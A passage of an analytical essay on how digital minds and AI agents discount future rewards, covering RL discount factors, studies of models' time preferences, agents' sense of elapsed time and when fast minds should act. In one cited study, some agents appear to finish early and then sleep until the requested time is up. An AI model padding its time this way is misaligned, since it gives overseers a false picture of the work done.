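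| γ per token | Expected reward, 1,000 tokens | Expected reward, 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.9999 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 0.999 | 0.33 | 0.65 |

With a discount factor (γ) of 0.999, training rewards answering early, even though a user who cares mainly about the answer would want the model to think longer. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports a similar effect in an experiment. When the reward for correctness was discounted more steeply, with a lower γ, the model quickly abandoned approaches that did not seem to lead to the answer at once.

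Developers can also subtract a fixed penalty for each token. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a model may then stop early to avoid further penalties instead of solving the problem. If a correct answer earns 1 and each token subtracts 0.001, solving a problem that takes 1,500 tokens earns −0.5, and giving up at once earns 0. With discounting at γ = 0.999 per token instead, the same solution still earns 0.22. Ayoub and colleagues treat a small penalty as equivalent to discounting, which is compatible with this warning because the problem arises when the penalties add up to more than the reward for a correct answer.

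*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) describes a project called Timely Machine, which gives models budgets in wall-clock seconds and rewards them for using the whole budget.

| Training rule | What counts as delay | Effect of running the same model ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1, no limit | Nothing | Same answer, ten times sooner |
| Discount or penalty per token | Tokens | Same answer, ten times sooner |
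| Limit in seconds | Wall-clock time | Room for ten times as many tokens |

A discount per token follows a version of the subjective clock, so it doesn't count time spent waiting. Suppose a model with γ = 0.9999 per token can work out a result in 2,000 tokens, or spend 50 tokens starting a simulation that runs for an hour. The reward keeps 82% of its value if the model does the reasoning and 99.5% if it starts the simulation, because the model produces no tokens while the simulation runs.

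### Money now or money later

Researchers have asked language models the kinds of questions psychologists ask people, and the results have shifted as the models changed. In *LLM economicus?* (2024), every model tested discounted money more steeply than humans do. More recent studies mostly find that models discount less steeply than humans do.

*EconEvals* provides the clearest numbers, covering 16 models released up to late 2025. Each model chose on a user's behalf between 100 dollars now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. The researchers repeated every question 20 times, swapped the order of the options in half of the repetitions, and estimated the single annual interest rate that best fitted each model's choices. Fourteen of the 16 models had rates below 8%. GPT-5 mini was the most patient at 3.8%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least at 11.4%. A reliability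 score, which would be 1 if one rate explained every choice, ranged from 0.75 to 0.98 and tended to be higher for newer models. Telling the model the user's name made almost no difference.

These rates closely resemble ordinary returns on savings and investments. A good financial adviser with no time preference would also turn down 101 dollars next year if the user could earn 4% elsewhere. So the choices may reflect the opportunity cost of the user's money and be weak evidence of how the model itself values the future.

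Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave models a standard questionnaire of 27 choices and fitted a hyperbolic curve to the answers. The models discounted three to eight times less steeply than people, with a constant below 0.005 per day against about 0.013 for humans. Still, if the curve holds for a full year, a dollar a year away is worth only 39 to 63 cents to these models, compared with roughly 90 to 96 cents in *EconEvals*. The two studies tested different models, but such a wide gap suggests that the way of asking has a large effect. Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe the preference as unstable across contexts. Reasoning step by step made a small version of Qwen3 more impatient and a larger version more patient.

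*Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models to choose between 1,000 dollars now and larger sums up to five years later. GPT-4o's choices fitted a hyperbola closely and an exponential curve poorly, and the hyperbolic fit improved with model size. The paper takes this as a sign that large models give considerable weight to the distant future. But a hyperbolic discounter also predictably reverses its plans, and a model may produce the curve because it learned from people whose choices follow it.

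Some results are hard to interpret as preferences at all. *Artificial Finance* (2025) compared seven models with people in 53 countries and found the models near the patient end of the range. Four of them had a discount factor above 1, which would mean that they value a dollar more the later it arrives. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models did not reliably become more willing to wait when the delay was shorter or the extra payment larger.

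Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models respect a deadline. They offered a choice between 20,000 dollars in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, but said that only results within one to five years would count, so only the earlier payment could arrive in time. Their small Qwen3 model picked the later payment about half the time, and its choice depended mainly on the order of the options. Of the 30 models they compared, only leading commercial ones such as the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 chose correctly in at least 95% of cases.

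Preferences like these are also easy to change. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that two reasoning models chose later rewards when prompted to be future-oriented. Rios-Sialer and colleagues directly changed the small Qwen3 model's internal activity while it chose between short-term and long-term continuations of a text. The strongest setting raised the odds of a long-term choice 3.4-fold. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) applies the same technique to advice about taking money now or later. So a developer who wants a patient model can probably get one, at least in its answers to such questions.

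### Do language models know how much time has passed?

An agent can discount by wall-clock time in its own work only if it can roughly estimate how much time has passed. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) explains why this is difficult for a language model. While the model writes, it could in principle estimate the time from the number of tokens, if it had access to its generation speed. Between messages it does no computing, and the next message may not show whether the user took a minute or a month to reply.

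In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models how long each of 68 tasks would take them, then timed them. GPT-5's typical estimate was about six times too long, and GPT-4o's was nearly four times too long. The models tended to give the minutes a person might need for tasks they finished in seconds. Two smaller open models guessed too low on average, but their guesses were not reliably related to the actual times. Estimates made afterwards were no better. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8, and in longer jobs with tools it reported "30 seconds" for runs of ten minutes.

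Newer agents do better, mainly because they can check a clock. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested three 2026 models, each inside the software its developer provides for long tasks. They assembled 222 tasks in coding, research, computer use and question answering, and asked the agents to work for set periods, from about a minute to 60 hours. In separate runs, the agents forecast how long a task would take or estimated afterwards how long it had taken.

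| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Increase in working time when asked for 16 times as long | 1.9 times | 5.0 times | 12.1 times |
| Typical error in forecasts | 2.6 times | 3.8 times | 2.9 times |
| Typical error in recall, with time cues removed | 2.6 times | 5.4 times | 2.6 times |

With timestamps in view, Sol's recall was off by only 7%. Many of the agents searched their own records for clock readings, so their good estimates came from reading the time rather than sensing it. Agents that kept to a schedule also didn't always work the whole time. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent appeared to finish and then put itself to sleep until the time was up. Stopping early might have been sensible, since asking agents to work about 16 times longer improved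 the score on only about a quarter of the tasks.

Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of how long it was asked to work. On open-ended tasks, such as improving a program that can always be made a little better, its working time followed the request much more closely. Swapping the software around the models changed little, so the differences come mostly from the models themselves. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suspect that models learn to control their working time through reinforcement learning that rewards following instructions about how long to work.

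Designers can also build in a clock. *ChronoState* (2026) feeds the elapsed wall-clock time into a language model as a hidden input, so that the model can judge whether old information is still usable. But a model may not use the time it is given. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a test in which agents with timestamps kept misjudging when to refresh old information.

### Choices about years, work in tokens

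When a model chooses 110 dollars in a year over 100 dollars now, it reads about the year but doesn't wait through it. Running the same model 1,000 times faster would not change the question or, apart from chance, the answer. In that sense, its stated preferences follow the calendar, but this is a result of how the experiment works. An emulation that has just been sped up would also judge "a month" by human habit, but living through months that feel much longer could change its mind. The model has no such experience. According to Mazyaki and colleagues, one model wrote that it had no inherent sense of time and had based its answer on studies of humans.

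A model's own conduct might depend on other kinds of delay, measured in the tokens it uses and the steps it takes, and on the limits on its run. A model could recommend a 30-year pension plan and still give up on a proof after 500 tokens because its training penalised length, while another could advise taking the money now and then work patiently for two days. Nobody has shown that patience in the questionnaires predicts patience on tasks, and *EconEvals* leaves open how far its interest rates apply even to other financial settings.

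A direct test would run one model at two speeds and let it choose between a quick, mediocre result and a better one that takes a fixed number of minutes. If the model discounts by wall-clock time, it should choose to wait equally often at both speeds. If it discounts by its own processing, it should choose the quick result more often at the faster speed, provided it stays active during the wait and can tell how long the wait is. The studies of money choices didn't vary the model's speed, and the timing studies didn't include a reward for waiting. The experiment should be feasible, since Garikaparthi notes that some companies already sell the same model at more than one speed.

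## What happens when a mind can change its own speed

A mind on a computer can slow itself down while it waits for a reward, or save its state and stop running until a set date. If it discounts by wall-clock time, neither changes what the reward is worth. But a mind that discounts by subjective time can choose how heavily to discount the reward, because it controls how much time it experiences before the reward arrives.

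As shown earlier, if a mind at speed k discounts at ρ per subjective year, a reward worth V after a wall-clock delay T is now worth

V · exp(−ρkT)

The mind may have no control over V, ρ or T, but it can lower k. As k approaches zero, so does the exponent, and the reward's present worth rises toward V. At a discount rate of 3% per subjective year, a reward one calendar month away is worth 8% of V to a mind that stays at k = 1,000, 99.75% if the mind slows to human speed, and 100% if it stops. Only the total subjective time matters, so the mind could also work at full speed for a day and stop for the rest of the month, in which case the reward would be worth 92% of V.

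A commenter in the 2010 LessWrong discussion of cryonics advised anyone with the technology to adjust their subjective time to get the best discounted rewards. The same idea underlies a suggestion by a reader of *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* that starship pilots slow their minds down for the trip. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) extend the idea to whole civilisations. They argue that even a civilisation that discounts the future could reasonably hibernate for a huge reward, as long as the risk is small and it gives up nothing else by sleeping.

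Tyler Cowen described a human version of this in a 2008 blog post about Krugman's paper on interstellar trade. A traveller leaves a penny in a savings account, flies at nearly the speed of light and comes home a billionaire, hardly any older. At 5% interest, this takes about 519 years by the planet's clocks. Cowen describes this as letting people lower their time preference by spending money on fuel. He believes the cost of fuel would then cap the real interest rate, presumably because a higher rate would lead more people to save and fly, and their savings would push the rate back down. The flight benefits only people who discount by the time they live through rather than by the planet's calendar.

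A digital mind needs hardly any fuel to pause, since a stopped program only takes up storage. This changes the earlier prediction that fast minds would end up in debt to slow ones. In Hanson's em economy, an em that stays awake at k = 1,000 would rather borrow 100 than lend 100 and get 200 back a month later. If it can sleep through the month, it values the 200 in full and would rather lend. But somebody has to stay awake to produce the interest. Cowen asks whether savings accounts would still pay interest if everyone boarded a fast ship, and leaves the question open.

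### What a pause costs

A pause mostly postpones a mind's work rather than eliminating it. Suppose a mind's hardware will last one more calendar year, or 1,000 subjective years at k = 1,000. Sleeping for a month removes 83 subjective years from the end of its life, which are worth practically nothing now at a discount rate of 3% per subjective year. If the hardware will last only two months, the same pause uses up half of the mind's remaining life. The mind then loses the equivalent of 2.5 undiscounted years, and the prize must be worth at least 2.7 such years to justify the sleep.

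Other people may lose more than the mind does when it sleeps. If a mind looking for a cure sleeps for a month, it won't notice the time passing, but its patients will be ill for a month longer. It would also be strange if planning to sleep until next month made the mind care more about their recovery then.

Outside dangers continue during a pause, so they limit how long a sleeper should wait. In the earlier example of a steadily filling tank, a mind at k = 1,000 that stayed awake did best to collect after 12 days. If it sleeps and faces a 1% risk per calendar year of losing everything, it does best to collect after 100 years. A human with the same 3% discount rate and the same risk would collect after 25 years. Sleeping therefore changes the fast mind from far less patient than the human to far more patient.

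A sleeping mind is also vulnerable to rivals, who have a thousand subjective years to prepare for each calendar year it sleeps if they run at k = 1,000. Sandberg and colleagues expect that a sleeping civilisation might wake to find latecomers in control of its territory, and would therefore leave automatic guards behind. The world may also change so much that the reward is no longer useful. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Hanson said that the em era might last only a year or two, and that he didn't know what would follow. An em that slept for three years to collect on a bond might wake up in a different era and find that nobody is left to pay it.

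A mind can keep watch by waking briefly now and then. Suppose it wakes once a week for one subjective hour, which takes 3.6 seconds at k = 1,000. Over ten calendar years, these checks add up to about 22 subjective days and reduce the value of the reward by less than 0.2%. Weekly checks are enough to guard against slow threats such as a failing power supply. They protect much less well against rivals running at k = 1,000, who have 19 subjective years to act between checks.

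Pausing also doesn't reduce the discount on rewards that the mind has to work for, because it stops the work as well as the discounting. If a proof takes 83 subjective years of thinking, finishing it is worth 8% of its full value at the outset, whatever the mind's speed. The mind could avoid the discount only by pausing while somebody else did the thinking.

Pausing removes a mind's impatience when the reward will arrive without its help and the impatience comes from the subjective wait, whether through pure time preference or boredom. It also works for a mind that cares less about its future self because it expects to change, since a paused mind doesn't change. It doesn't help a mind that wants the reward soon because it could earn interest, faces outside danger or competition, or discounts by wall-clock time.

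### Sleeping for a trillion years

Sandberg and colleagues take the argument to an extreme to explain why humans see no aliens. They suggest that advanced civilisations may be sleeping until the universe cools. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit of computer memory is proportional to the temperature of whatever absorbs the heat. The radiation that fills space will keep cooling for about 1.4 trillion years, and by then the same energy could power up to 10^30 times as much computation.

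A civilisation that discounts at 3% per calendar year would wait at most 2,300 years for a reward 10^30 times larger. One that discounts by subjective time could sleep through the whole 1.4 trillion years, but even then waiting is worth it on average only if the risk of losing everything stays below about one in 20 billion per year. Its members would also have to agree to wait, and those with different time preferences might want to start early. Sandberg and colleagues think a mature civilisation could have solved both problems.

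Waiting for a colder universe may bring no reward. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, point out that a computer does not have to dump its waste heat into empty space. It can use up existing differences in the matter around it, such as the difference between a hot body and a cold one, and these can be used to erase as many bits today as in a colder universe. A civilisation therefore gains nothing by waiting until it controls all the matter it can reach and has used up these differences, even if it could sleep without losing anything. In the meantime, the falling temperature gives it one more reason to expand quickly.

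If waiting does increase a sleeper's resources, it may never have a reason to wake. Savings that grow at 5% a year are always worth more next year, and for a sleeping mind no discount offsets the growth. Even with a 1% yearly risk of losing the savings, each further year of sleep raises their expected value by about 4%. Sandberg and colleagues call this the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". The civilisations they describe avoid it because the universe eventually stops getting colder.

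*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes an economic model by Stachurski and Zhang that has a related limit. The discount factor can depend on circumstances, but it must average less than one in the long run. A mind that sleeps indefinitely has a factor of exactly one, so it fails this condition and may have no best plan. It would have to set a date to wake up and spend.

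### Actions with no decisions inside them

Reinforcement learning can produce the same behaviour by accident. If the discount factor γ applies once per decision, a long action works like a sleep because the agent makes no decisions until it ends.

| Option | Prize | Value with γ per decision | Value with γ per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty actions of one minute each | 10 | 8.18 | 8.18 |
| One action of ten hours | 9 | 8.91 | 0.02 |

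If the agent discounts by γ per decision, it spends ten hours getting the smaller prize when it could get the larger one in twenty minutes. The semi-Markov rule described earlier, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also sets out, removes this bias.

Williams, Schlossman and colleagues (2021) show in *Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces* that the bias arises whenever an agent chooses how long its actions last and receives a single positive reward at the end. If two plans earn the same reward, the one with fewer decisions has its reward discounted less. They welcome this because long actions carry the agent further during training, which helps it explore. They trained a program to steer a simulated space shuttle back into the atmosphere with actions of 2 to 30 seconds. It generally chose longer actions, except when making fine adjustments,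 and it travelled 18% further in latitude than a program that made a decision every two seconds.

The experiment used a γ of 0.9999, which makes the bias modest. On a half-hour flight, the final reward would keep 99.4% of its value with 30-second actions and 91.4% with 2-second ones. Since γ was the same in every run, the experiment can't show how much of the preference for long actions came from discounting.

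Some designers accept this error. The planner in *Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning* (2026) applies the same discount to every high-level action, however long it lasts, and the paper proves a limit on how far this can distort the planner's estimates. The distortion is small if most actions last close to a chosen reference length. If the reference is 10 steps and γ is 0.99 per step, the planner multiplies the value of whatever follows an action by 0.90. That is nearly right for an action of 12 steps, where the correct figure is 0.89, but much too high for one of 60 steps, where it is 0.55. An agent that can put itself to sleep has actions of almost any length, so a fixed discount suits it badly.

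### Rankings that flip with speed

Changing a mind's speed can also make it reverse its plans. Suppose a mind discounts at 3% per subjective year and can choose between 100 on day 30 and 150 on day 60. It now runs at k = 1, but on day 10 its owner will speed it up to k = 1,000.

| When and how the mind values the rewards | 100 on day 30 | 150 on day 60 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0, assuming it stays at k = 1 | 99.8 | 149.3 | 150 |
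| Day 0, allowing for the speed-up | 19.3 | 2.5 | 100 |
| Day 10, just after the speed-up | 19.3 | 2.5 | 100 |
| Day 10, if it can sleep until the payment | 100 | 150 | 150 |

The mind reverses its choice only if it ignored the speed-up on day 0, either because it didn't know about it or because it measured future delays at its present speed. A new human emulation would probably measure them that way out of habit. A mind that allows for the speed-up chooses the 100 from the start and doesn't switch.

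This agrees with a theorem by Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*. They prove that an agent whose discount function changes over time will stick to its plans in every environment only if the relative weights of any two future dates stay the same. Its later weights must all be the earlier ones multiplied by a common factor. Let S(t) be the subjective time that the mind will have lived through by date t. At an earlier date s, a reward at t has the weight

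exp(−ρ(S(t) − S(s))) = exp(ρS(s)) · exp(−ρS(t))

The first factor is the same for every reward, so the ranking doesn't depend on s. If the mind forecasts S wrongly, its weights change when it learns the truth, and the ranking can flip.

A trader who knows about the speed-up could profit from a mind that ignores it. Suppose the mind owns the right to 100 on day 30. On day 0, the trader offers it 101 on day 60 instead, and the mind accepts, because at k = 1 an extra month's delay reduces a payment's value by only a quarter of a per cent. On day 10, the trader offers 9 on day 30 in return for the 101. The mind now prefers anything above 8.6 on day 30 to 101 on day 60, so it accepts again and ends up with 9 on day 30 instead of its original 100.

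Economists call such a series of losing trades a money pump or Dutch book. Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, gives an example with a person who gives each later day half the weight of today. On the first day, this person wrongly expects to weigh the second and third days equally when the second arrives. The person starts with 3, 2 and 1 units to consume over the three days. After two trades that each look acceptable at the time, the person has 2.91, 1.84 and 0.92, which is less on every day. Someone who foresees the change of preference keeps the original amounts.

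The pump also fails if traders compete. *Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv, 2007) shows that competitive markets protect people with inconsistent preferences from many forms of exploitation. In the example above, a rival trader would pay nearly 101 on day 30 for the promise of 101 on day 60, so the mind would have no reason to sell it for 9. An earlier version (Yariv and Laibson, 2004) adds that when trading is costly, Dutch books are plausible only if people misjudge their own future behaviour, as this mind does. A very fast mind might have less protection than a human, because few traders could answer its offers before it lost patience.

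Competition doesn't prevent every loss. In another of Laibson's examples, a person with the same preferences starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units and foresees the change correctly. Trading at fair prices still leaves the person with 3, 2 and 1, and on each of the three days they like this less than the original allocation. They would do better to make a binding commitment on the first day. Lattimore and Hutter likewise note that an agent may gain by giving something up to commit itself before it becomes short-sighted. A mind that expects a speed-up could lock in the later payment or, more simply, arrange to be asleep until it arrives.

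Discounting at a constant rate per calendar year avoids these reversals. At 3% per calendar year, the mind prefers the 150 on both day 0 and day 10, whatever its speed and whether or not it expected the change. The rate must be constant because hyperbolic discounters reverse their plans even if their speed never changes.

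## How long a fast mind should think before it acts

A mind at k = 1,000 can spend a subjective week on a decision and still answer in about ten minutes. Speed could therefore make a mind more deliberate instead of more impatient. Whether it does depends on how much the extra thought improves the decision and how much is lost by waiting.

### When to stop thinking

Under Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's standard rule, as *Cognitive Friction* (2026) summarises it, an agent should stop computing once what it loses by computing outweighs the expected improvement in its decision. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, turn a rule of this kind into a formula for cases such as a doctor who refines a diagnosis while the patient gets worse. The doctor's first minutes of thought help a lot and later ones help less, so at some point another minute does more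 harm than good.

Suppose the quality of a decision after s units of subjective thought is

1 − exp(−s/a)

where 1 is the best possible decision and a measures how hard the problem is. If a is one day, quality reaches 63% after a day and 95% after three. The decision pays off as soon as the mind acts. For a mind that discounts at r per calendar year, thinking for s takes s/k of calendar time, so the value of the decision is

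(1 − exp(−s/a)) · exp(−rs/k)

A little more thought raises the quality at a rate of exp(−s/a)/a, and the delay costs r/k times the quality reached so far. The mind should stop when the two are equal, which happens at

s = a · ln(1 + k/(ar))

If the mind instead discounts at ρ per subjective year, its speed cancels out:

s = a · ln(1 + 1/(aρ))

The table uses a = one day and a discount rate of 5% a year.

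| Speed factor k | Thinking time, calendar discounter | Wall-clock time this takes | Thinking time, subjective discounter | Wall-clock time this takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.1 subjective days | 5.8 years | 8.9 subjective days | 24 years |
| 1 | 8.9 days | 8.9 days | 8.9 days | 8.9 days |
| 1,000 | 15.8 subjective days | 23 minutes | 8.9 subjective days | 13 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 22.7 subjective days | 2 seconds | 8.9 subjective days | 0.8 seconds |

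A mind that discounts by calendar time thinks longer the faster it runs, but only by about 2.3 subjective days for each tenfold speedup. A mind that discounts by subjective time thinks for exactly as many subjective days as a human, whatever its speed. If 4 percentage points of the 5% discount rate depend on calendar time and 1 depends on subjective time, a mind at k = 1,000 thinks for 10.5 subjective days, and running faster than that adds almost no thinking time.

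The calendar discounter's extra week is worth very little here, because after 8.9 days the decision is already within 0.014% of the best possible. Longer thinking helps more on harder problems. Horvitz and Breese also consider a case where the shortfall from a perfect answer shrinks as a power of thinking time. If the shortfall after s subjective days is 1/s, and delay costs 5% of the full value per calendar year, the best subjective thinking time grows with the square root of speed. A human should think for about 85 days, and a mind at k = 1,000 for 7.4 subjective years, or less than three calendar days. The combined loss from imperfection and delay is 2.3% for the human and 0.07% for the fast mind.

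Speed helps most when events in the outside world are urgent. Suppose a fire is spreading through a warehouse and the value of any plan to fight it halves every hour. If *a* is still one day, a human should act after 1.4 hours with a poor plan, and can expect about 2% of the full value. A mind at *k* = 1,000 should think for 4.1 subjective days, which is about six minutes of wall-clock time, and can expect 92%.

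### Agents in a world that does not wait

Current AI agents do much worse at tasks when the world doesn't wait for them to think. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 50 tasks, such as winning an online auction or steering a snake in a video game. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each completed 70% of the tasks when the world paused while they thought, but 14% and 24%, respectively, when it kept moving. In the games, human participants acted about every 0.9 seconds and succeeded 72% of the time, while the agents took 3 to 11 seconds per action and the best of them succeeded 32% of the time. More reasoning effort helped all six models tested when the world paused, but had mixed effects when it didn't.

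Agents also have to learn when to stop thinking. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a small language model on the games Frogger and Snake, where the game moves on after the model has written a set number of tokens. Cutting that number from 400 to 50 is like slowing the mind eightfold. A model trained on games that paused while it reasoned lost at least 97% of its reward under the greatest time pressure. A model trained on games that kept moving and sent it new observations as it reasoned lost only 18% on familiar tasks. It did best when the time pressure in training started low and rose in stages.

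Habits learned at one speed can therefore be wrong at another. A newly accelerated emulation might keep to human thinking times even when it had time to think much longer.

Some problems also improve less smoothly than the formula assumes. For example, a proof may be useless until its last step. Salla and Stepputtis (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, point out that stopping at the first step that isn't worth taking on its own is best only if the gains never grow. Otherwise, a later gain can justify continuing through an unhelpful step. They trained policies to decide when to stop, with at most eight steps of internal computation per decision. The policies used 3.3 steps on average and beat the best fixed number of steps on seven of twelve tasks, but did worse on four.

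### Cheap thought, expensive waiting

Subjective discounting doesn't shorten how long a mind should think, even when the reward comes long after the decision. Suppose the reward arrives one calendar month after the mind acts. At k = 1,000 and 5% per subjective year, discounting over that month reduces the reward to 1.5% of its value. But this reduction is the same however long the mind thinks first, so it should still think for 8.9 days. If the reward arrives on a fixed date whatever the mind does, discounting gives it no reason to stop thinking before the last moment when it can still act usefully.

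A fast mind that discounts by subjective time loses a lot of value when it waits for events in the outside world. Suppose it could order a laboratory test before deciding. If the test takes one calendar day, the result has to make the decision 15% better to justify the delay. If it takes a month, the decision has to become about 65 times better. A mind that discounts by calendar time needs improvements of only 0.014% and 0.4%. A fast subjective discounter would therefore reason as carefully as a human but run far fewer experiments, and it might gamble to avoid a wait.

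A fast mind that discounts the future by subjective time can act quickly without being hasty by its own values. Suppose thought alone gives a decision a quality of 60%, and a week-long test would raise this to 95%. After discounting for the delay, the better decision is worth only 36% to the mind today, so it acts at once. But if the decision is about a patient's treatment, the patient gets a worse decision because the mind avoided a delay that hardly matters to the patient.

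### A patient agent that looks impatient

Speed might also reduce some of the discounting itself. Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, describe an agent that cares equally about every date but can't predict precisely how good future events will be. It imagines an event and gets a signal, which is the event's true value plus random noise. The further away the event is, the greater the noise. Because the agent knows that its imagination is unreliable, it moves its estimate towards μ, the average value of events of that kind:

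estimate = μ + D(t) · (signal − μ)

If the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay t, the weight on the signal is

D(t) = 1 / (1 + αt)

where α is the variance of the noise at a delay of one year, divided by the variance of the events' true values. If μ is zero, the agent on average values a reward at D(t) times its true worth. To an observer, it looks like a hyperbolic discounter, and it even reverses its choices as events come closer and its forecasts improve. But it has no wish to bind itself to a plan, because it expects to know more later.

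Gabaix and Laibson note that averaging n simulations divides the variance of the noise by n. The weight then becomes 1/(1 + αt/n), provided the errors are independent. The table uses α = 0.1 per year.

| Simulations | Weight at 1 year | Weight at 10 years | Weight at 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| 10 | 99% | 91% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

A mind at k = 1,000 can run a thousand simulations in the time a human needs for one. It then gives a reward 83 years away the same weight that the human gives a reward next month. Under subjective discounting, it instead gives a reward next month the weight that the human gives a reward 83 years away.

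Better forecasts don't always favour waiting. If events of some kind are usually worth 1 but a particular one is worth only 0.5, the agent overrates that event while it is still far off, and further simulation lowers the estimate.

Simulation also removes only the noise that comes from the mind's own imagination. In one of Gabaix and Laibson's examples, a driver sees a distant pothole. Hitting it would bring a loss of 4 and avoiding it a loss of 2, but hitting the average pothole brings a loss of only 1. The driver's estimate of the loss from hitting this one averages 1.3, so the driver stays on course. With five independent estimates, the average would rise to about 2.1 and the driver would swerve. But if distance blurs the pothole in the same way every time, looking again won't help, and the driver has to get closer to learn more.

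In a second version of the model, a future event is made up of N building blocks, and an agent that has worked out n of them gives the event a weight of n/N. Gabaix and Laibson mention that some blocks may be unknowable in advance, but leave this out of the model. If it were included, and 40 of 100 blocks depended on accidents or discoveries that nobody can foresee, the weight couldn't rise above 60%, however fast the mind thinks. Gabaix and Laibson also treat the danger of losing the reward, through death or a broken promise, as a separate cause of discounting. Better forecasting may give a more accurate estimate of that danger without reducing it.

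### People who get time to think

Experiments on humans support the idea that thought can make choices more patient. Imas, Kuhn and Mironova (2016), in *Waiting to Choose*, had online workers divide a set of tasks between two hours of work. Putting tasks off usually meant doing more of them in total. People who chose immediately put all the tasks in the first hour in 46% of their choices, compared with 73% for people who learned about the choice an hour before making it. People who waited an hour but learned about the choice only afterwards chose much like those who hadn't waited. The time to think about the choice therefore seems to have mattered, and a mind at k = 1,000 could do an hour of thinking in 3.6 seconds of wall-clock time.

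Imas and colleagues found a similar effect at a grocery shop in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where customers received coupons that gained a bag of flour for each day they were kept, up to five bags. Of the customers who could redeem a coupon on the day they got it, 25% did so at the first opportunity, compared with 9% of those who had to wait until the next day. They could not rule out every other explanation for the shop result.

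With more thought, a fast mind may still discount the future somewhat, but at a more constant rate. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, asked people to value immediate payments described in complicated ways, such as 50 dollars shrunk twelve times by 4%, which comes to about 31 dollars. These problems involve no delay, yet the answers followed nearly the same hyperbolic pattern as choices about delayed money. People undervalued payments that shrank a few times and overvalued those that shrank many times. If a fast mind corrected the same errors in its choices over time, it might become more patient about next month but less patient about the distant future. In the experiments with real delays, people who were confident in their choices discounted at a nearly constant rate.

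### Evidence arrives at the world's pace

Thinking faster doesn't make information arrive sooner. Sandberg argues that when computers are fast, the slow arrival of information will often limit decisions more than calculation speed. A mind can act earlier, but on less evidence and at greater risk. The main limit on how soon it acts may be how much uncertainty is acceptable.

If a fast mind's camera takes pictures a thousand times faster than normal, each picture collects a thousandth of the light. If a normal picture records 10,000 photons at one point in the image, random variation is about 1%. The faster picture records 10, and the variation is about 32%. The mind can combine a thousand of these pictures to get a clear view, but that takes as long as one normal picture.

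Sandberg gives the example of nuclear missiles, which would take about five minutes to fly between Islamabad and Delhi. For a mind at k = 1,000, those minutes last three and a half subjective days. It could examine every possible explanation for a radar signal, but it would get no more radar readings than a human officer. It might feel that it had studied the question for days, and become more confident than a few minutes of data justify.

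The world is also slow to respond to a fast mind's actions. Someone who turns up a shower's hot tap again before the first turn has taken effect may get scalded. A fast mind could make hundreds of such corrections before it saw the result of the first. Sandberg adds that a quick choice, especially one that releases information or uses up something irreplaceable, can remove options for later choosers, who will probably know more. Waiting can also be dangerous, so the best time to act depends on whether useful evidence will arrive before harm does.

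### What an idle day costs

A fast mind loses more work in an idle hour than a slow one does. Suppose a mind's other work earns 100 per subjective day, and it faces a decision where thinking can gain it up to 10,000. Each subjective day of thought shrinks the remaining gain by a factor of e (about 2.7). Ignoring discounting, the mind should think for 4.6 subjective days, whatever its speed, because by then further thought adds value at a rate of only 100 per day. But if it sits idle for one calendar day while waiting for a test, it forgoes 100 at normal speed (k = 1) and 100,000 at 1,000 times that speed (k = 1,000), which is ten times the most the decision could be worth.

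The mind can avoid most of this loss by working on something else in the meantime. Pausing doesn't help, because a paused mind gets nothing done. Sandberg also shows that when processes speed up and switching takes little time, it can become rational to sample more tasks before settling on the best. Trying ten tasks for a subjective day each would take a human ten days but a mind at k = 1,000 less than 15 minutes, so an observer might mistake this sampling for a short attention span.

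### Races between fast minds

Competition can make even a perfectly patient mind act early. Suppose a mind and its rival want the same prize, and the first to act gets it. The rival may act at any moment, on average once per day of its own time. The risk of losing the prize then works like a discount rate, and the best thinking time depends on the mind's speed relative to its rival's. With a = one day and no other discounting, the formula gives these results.

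| Speed relative to the rival | Subjective thinking time | Quality of the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times faster | 6.9 days | 99.9% |
| Equal | 17 hours | 50% |
| 1,000 times slower | 86 seconds | 0.1% |

If both minds speed up a thousandfold, each still thinks for only 17 subjective hours before acting, which now takes one minute of wall-clock time. If they could agree to think for a subjective week, each would make a decision nearly twice as good and have the same chance of winning as before. Sandberg describes a similar problem among teams racing to build the first transformative AI. If safety work slows a team down, competition leads them all to do too little of it, and knowing about each other's progress can increase the danger.

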